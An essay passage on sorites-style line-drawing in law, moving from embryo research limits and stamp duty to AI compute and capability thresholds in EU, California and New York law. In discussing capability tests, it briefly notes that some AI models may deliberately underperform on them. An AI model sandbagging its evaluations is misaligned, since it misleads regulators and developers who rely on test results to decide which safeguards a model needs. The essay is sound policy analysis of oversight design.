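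Supporters of an extension rely most heavily on its benefits. Scientists know little about days 14 to 28, when the first tissues and organs begin to form, and research on that period might explain some miscarriages and congenital conditions. This is a serious reason, but it doesn't justify stopping at any particular day, since there will be more to learn after day 28 too. The case for 28 days is therefore a reasoned revision to the extent that it rests on the absence of pain. If a future committee proposes 42 days and its only reason is that the research would be useful, the people who predicted a slide will have a much stronger case.

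Chan compares a limit to a fence that people can stand behind to survey the ground ahead before they decide whether to move it. But Chan notes that defenders of embryo research have often cited the 14-day limit as the safeguard against a slippery slope. If Parliament moves that limit, the public may reasonably trust the next one less.

### Would a graduated rule be better?

If the cases lie on a continuum, perhaps the law's response should too. The legal scholar Adam Kolber calls a law "smooth" if gradual changes in the facts produce gradual changes in the legal result, and "bumpy" if a tiny change in the facts can produce a large one. He points out that many laws are bumpy even though they deal with things that come in degrees, such as blame and harm. British stamp duty on house purchases was bumpy until December 2014, when it moved to a graduated scale. Under the old system, the buyer of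 a £250,000 house paid 1% of the price, or £2,500. At £250,001 the rate was 3% of the whole price, so the extra pound cost the buyer about £5,000 in tax.

If the results at the two ends of a series of *n* cases differ by *D*, the average difference between neighbours is *D*/(*n* − 1), so at least one pair must differ by at least that much. A sharp line puts the whole of *D* between one pair, while an even scale spreads it equally across all of them. With 101 cases and a total difference of £5,000, an even scale keeps the difference between neighbours to £50. The complaint about neighbours is therefore a reason to prefer a graduated rule to a sharp line, though it can't help anyone choose between two sharp lines.

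Defenders of sharp lines usually argue that they are easier to know in advance and to enforce. A laboratory can plan around a 14-day limit, and an inspector can easily check whether it was exceeded. Checking whether a project needed 20 days is much harder. A graduated rule also requires exact numbers, because someone has to decide where the scale starts and ends and how steeply it rises. Each of these numbers matters less than a single cutoff would, but there are more of them to dispute.

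Many outcomes, such as the destruction of an embryo or the execution of a prisoner, don't come in degrees. But the law can vary how much justification it requires for them, as the HFEA's proposal would. *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo* explains that between days 14 and 28, researchers would have to persuade a licence committee, project by project, that they needed the number of days they requested. Similarly, in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court struck down a rigid IQ cutoff at 70 because IQ scores have a margin of error of several points, and required Florida to let prisoners near the line present other evidence.

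Sorites with precedent is also most likely to operate within a range where decisions are made case by case. A committee that has allowed one team 20 days will find it awkward to refuse the next team 21. Under the HFEA's proposal, that drift would have to stop at day 28, so the graduated part of the rule depends on a sharp line at its end.

Taxes and fines suit a smooth rule, since they are already amounts of money and the state has to measure the price or the speed anyway. A sharp line is easier to defend where the answer has to be yes or no, the test is easy to apply, and the people it binds have a motive to push the limit. It also needs something to count, such as days since fertilisation. Researchers can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and Chan points out that these have no moment of fertilisation and therefore no day zero. A 14-day limit has no clear meaning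 for them, however well it has worked for embryos.

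## Are AI compute and capability thresholds arbitrary?

Legislators have recently begun to draw lines on a continuum for artificial intelligence. An AI model learns by adjusting numbers in response to data, and its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A rule with a compute threshold covers only models whose training compute is above a set number. AI companies also use capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards.

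The EU AI Act has the lowest of the main legal compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition, and enforcement starts in January 2027.

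### A sorites in chip-weeks

An A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at peak speed, as Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The EU line is therefore about 53,000 chip-weeks from zero, which invites a familiar argument:

1. A model trained for no chip-weeks poses no systemic risk.
2. If a model poses no systemic risk, one more chip-week of training would not make it pose one.
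3. So a model trained for 53,000 chip-weeks poses no systemic risk, and neither does one trained for 53 million.

One chip-week is about 0.002% of the EU figure, so the tolerance premise is as tempting and as unreliable here as it is for grains of wheat. A company with 10,000 of these chips could reach the EU figure in under six weeks.

The EU figure is only partly arbitrary. Regulators have a reason to draw a line somewhere, because they cannot examine every model in depth and most models pose no large-scale risk. The only reason to prefer exactly 10²⁵ operations to 1.1 × 10²⁵ is that it is a round number. But the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a 10% difference amounts to about 25 days of growth. Heim and Koessler similarly say that there is no standard method for counting operations, but that the details hardly matter at this rate of growth.

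The order of magnitude is harder to defend. Legislators choose among powers of ten, so the realistic alternatives to 10²⁵ are 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, and a factor of ten matters a great deal. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and for one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. They put the most advanced models of the time between those two sizes. The EU line therefore covered a handful of existing models, while a line at 10²⁶ would probably have covered only future ones.

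Either choice was defensible in 2024. But if growth has continued at the same rate, the most advanced models now use almost thirty times as much compute as they did then, far more than the EU threshold. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The official text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10²⁵.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

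Compute has the advantage of being easy to measure early. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the model. Developers also can't easily get around a compute threshold, since using less compute generally makes the model weaker. A regulator can learn more about risk from tests of a model's abilities, but only once there is a model to test. Companies may also choose tests that suit them, and some models may deliberately underperform.

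Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine, and test results to decide which safeguards to require. In general, they think a cruder proxy should trigger lighter and less final duties. EU law already treats online platforms this way by requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks.

The AI Act partly follows the same principle, because its presumption is rebuttable. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can try to show, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. A developer just over the threshold can argue its case, much as a Florida prisoner with an IQ score near 70 now can.

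This makes the complaint about near-identical models on either side of the line much less serious. Their developers must do different amounts of paperwork, but both models may still go on sale. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. They think a register of large models would at worst give a few companies unnecessary paperwork, a burden they call practically negligible. That is plausible for a register but less so for heavier duties. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that small companies unable to undergo an audit might give up on launching products.

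### What compute misses

A filter can also fail by letting dangerous models through. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. In the summary of her argument in *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and the thresholds ignore what people can get out of a model after training it. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the limited purpose of a threshold. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 10²⁵ is meant to measure danger, but the threshold still fails as a filter if dangerous models start to appear below it.

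As training methods improve, models with a given ability could fall below a fixed compute threshold. Suppose the compute needed for that ability halves every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below the EU threshold. This is a reason to lower the threshold over time. But there are also reasons to raise it. Better methods and cheaper chips bring more small developers over any fixed threshold, and regulators may learn that models just above it are harmless. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler say it isn't obvious which way a threshold should move. Not knowing the direction is a bigger problem for a rule-maker than being unable to justify the exact number.

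Developers have also changed how they use compute. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the first large training run, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were using pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model learns from rewards, had become more important, and so had test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering.

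The California and New York laws count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and a recital to the EU Act also counts later training. That choice has held up better than Heim and Koessler's advice. But none of these laws counts test-time compute. Ansari suggests that if a model that answers in one pass needs 10²⁶ training operations to gain an ability, a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer might need only 10²⁴. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a gap that large would put the second model a factor of ten below the EU threshold, even though it had the same ability.

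One remedy is to let high compute bring a model under strict rules without letting low compute exempt it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling" when regulators decide how strictly to control a system. The EU Act already does something similar, since the Commission can apply strict rules to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold.

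### A thousandfold disagreement

Some people want to use compute thresholds to prohibit training, not just to trigger paperwork. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set a fixed limit on training compute. The limits are 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷, so the highest is 1,000 times the lowest.

Thresholds can differ a thousandfold for good reason. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models in general and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Specialised biology models typically need far less compute than general ones. But the four proposals all aim to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, so a difference in subject doesn't explain the gap between them. The gap suggests that nobody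 knows precisely how much training makes a model too dangerous to build, or how large a safety margin to leave.

There is more agreement among the four proposals than their limits suggest. The two that would prohibit training above 10²⁷ would also require a licence above 10²⁵, so all four would either license or prohibit training above 10²⁵, which is also the EU figure. They differ mainly on where licensing should give way to prohibition. On Heim and Koessler's principle, a crude proxy is least suitable for that decision.

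One reason to prefer some ranges for a compute threshold over others is that they are easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but that much smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings. An H100, a newer and faster chip than the A100, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak speed. At that speed, a hidden site with 1,000 of them could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, but would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁷. A lower limit is therefore much easier to break in secret, although it leaves a larger margin of safety if everyone obeys it.

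### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds come closer to what matters, but their terms are vague. California's law lets large developers define their own thresholds, but it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A court can count deaths and injuries, but it has no such test for a material contribution. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons such as biological ones. That phrase is open to a sorites argument, since one more useful hint never seems to turn insignificant help into significant help.

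Borderline cases soon appeared. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards. It said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In effect, both companies began applying safeguards unless they could show that a model lacked the dangerous ability. This errs on the side of caution, but it still leaves borderline cases, because someone must decide how much evidence is enough.

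Some of this doubt came from ignorance about what the models could do. Better tests would reduce that ignorance, but they cannot settle how much help counts as significant. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies the sorites paradox to the word "safe" and argues that mathematics alone cannot remove its vagueness, so developers need to deliberate with the people their systems affect. That seems right, but the paper's account of epistemicism is less convincing. It says that more information might reveal where a vague term's boundary lies, whereas epistemicists usually hold that nobody can find it.

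A vague threshold can still have clear cases. Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to break into well-protected computer networks without human help, and a model does so in every test. That model has crossed the threshold, even if nobody can say exactly where it lies. It was hard to tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a different threshold, but that would be no reason to doubt that this model has crossed this one.

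Vagueness matters more when the penalty is a ban. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with listed "precursor" traits. Courts can apply a list more easily than the word "superintelligence", but where a trait comes in degrees, someone still has to decide how much is too much. *Reason* magazine objected in November, under the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. If that is correct, and the sponsors meant to stop only future systems, the line is in the wrong place, and more precise wording would help only if it also moved the line.

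### Will the rules creep outward or give way?

"Why 10²⁵?" is an arbitrary-result argument in Williams's sense. The best possible answer, as for any line on a continuum, is to give good reasons for choosing the region around it. Two other worries are horrible-result arguments. Some people fear that modest reporting rules will grow into heavy regulation, and others that governments and companies will loosen the limits whenever models reach them. Both are predictions, and the best evidence for or against them is what people have done to the rules so far.

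Casper and colleagues, who discuss the first worry as a "slippery slope toward overreach", accept that regulatory creep is real and can harm companies. But they argue that if reporting rules led to stricter ones, it would be because the information persuaded policymakers, and a democratic society should not need protection from such information. This resembles Douglas's point that people further down a slope may have learned something. It is a good reply to the claim that reporting rules make heavy regulation inevitable. However, a causal slope requires only that the rules make it more likely, and a regulator with staff and a register of companies may expand its role for reasons other than evidence.

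The American record so far is short, and most of it shows regulation loosening rather than tightening. Trump revoked the federal order. In California, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a state body could have changed the compute threshold from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the law that passed a year later relies mainly on disclosure. Before New York's law took effect, legislators cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

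One of New York's changes did widen the law to cover more models by removing a cost condition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the original version, like SB 1047, applied only to models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million. However, the heaviest duties now apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

People who fear regulatory creep can also point to the laws themselves. California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Starting in 2028, New York's regulator must publish annual reports, which may recommend changes to the law. These are open plans to consider extending the laws, but they tie any extension to new evidence of danger, whereas in sorites with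 precedent each step only needs to be close to the last.

The second worry is more about the purpose of a threshold. The European Commission says it may update the EU figure so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". If it raised the figure every time the frontier moved, a model that needed scrutiny one year could escape it the next without having become any safer. The experts who judged each new "Vermeer" against the latest forgeries made a similar mistake. The Commission has not yet raised the figure in this way, and a higher figure would be reasonable if tests showed that models just above 10²⁵ were harmless.

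Companies can change their own thresholds more easily than legislators can change a law. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But the change would be triggered by a competitor's behaviour, not by new evidence that OpenAI's own model is safe. The California and New York laws now require large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. A company can still loosen its limits, but outsiders can compare the new version with the first one as well as the previous one.
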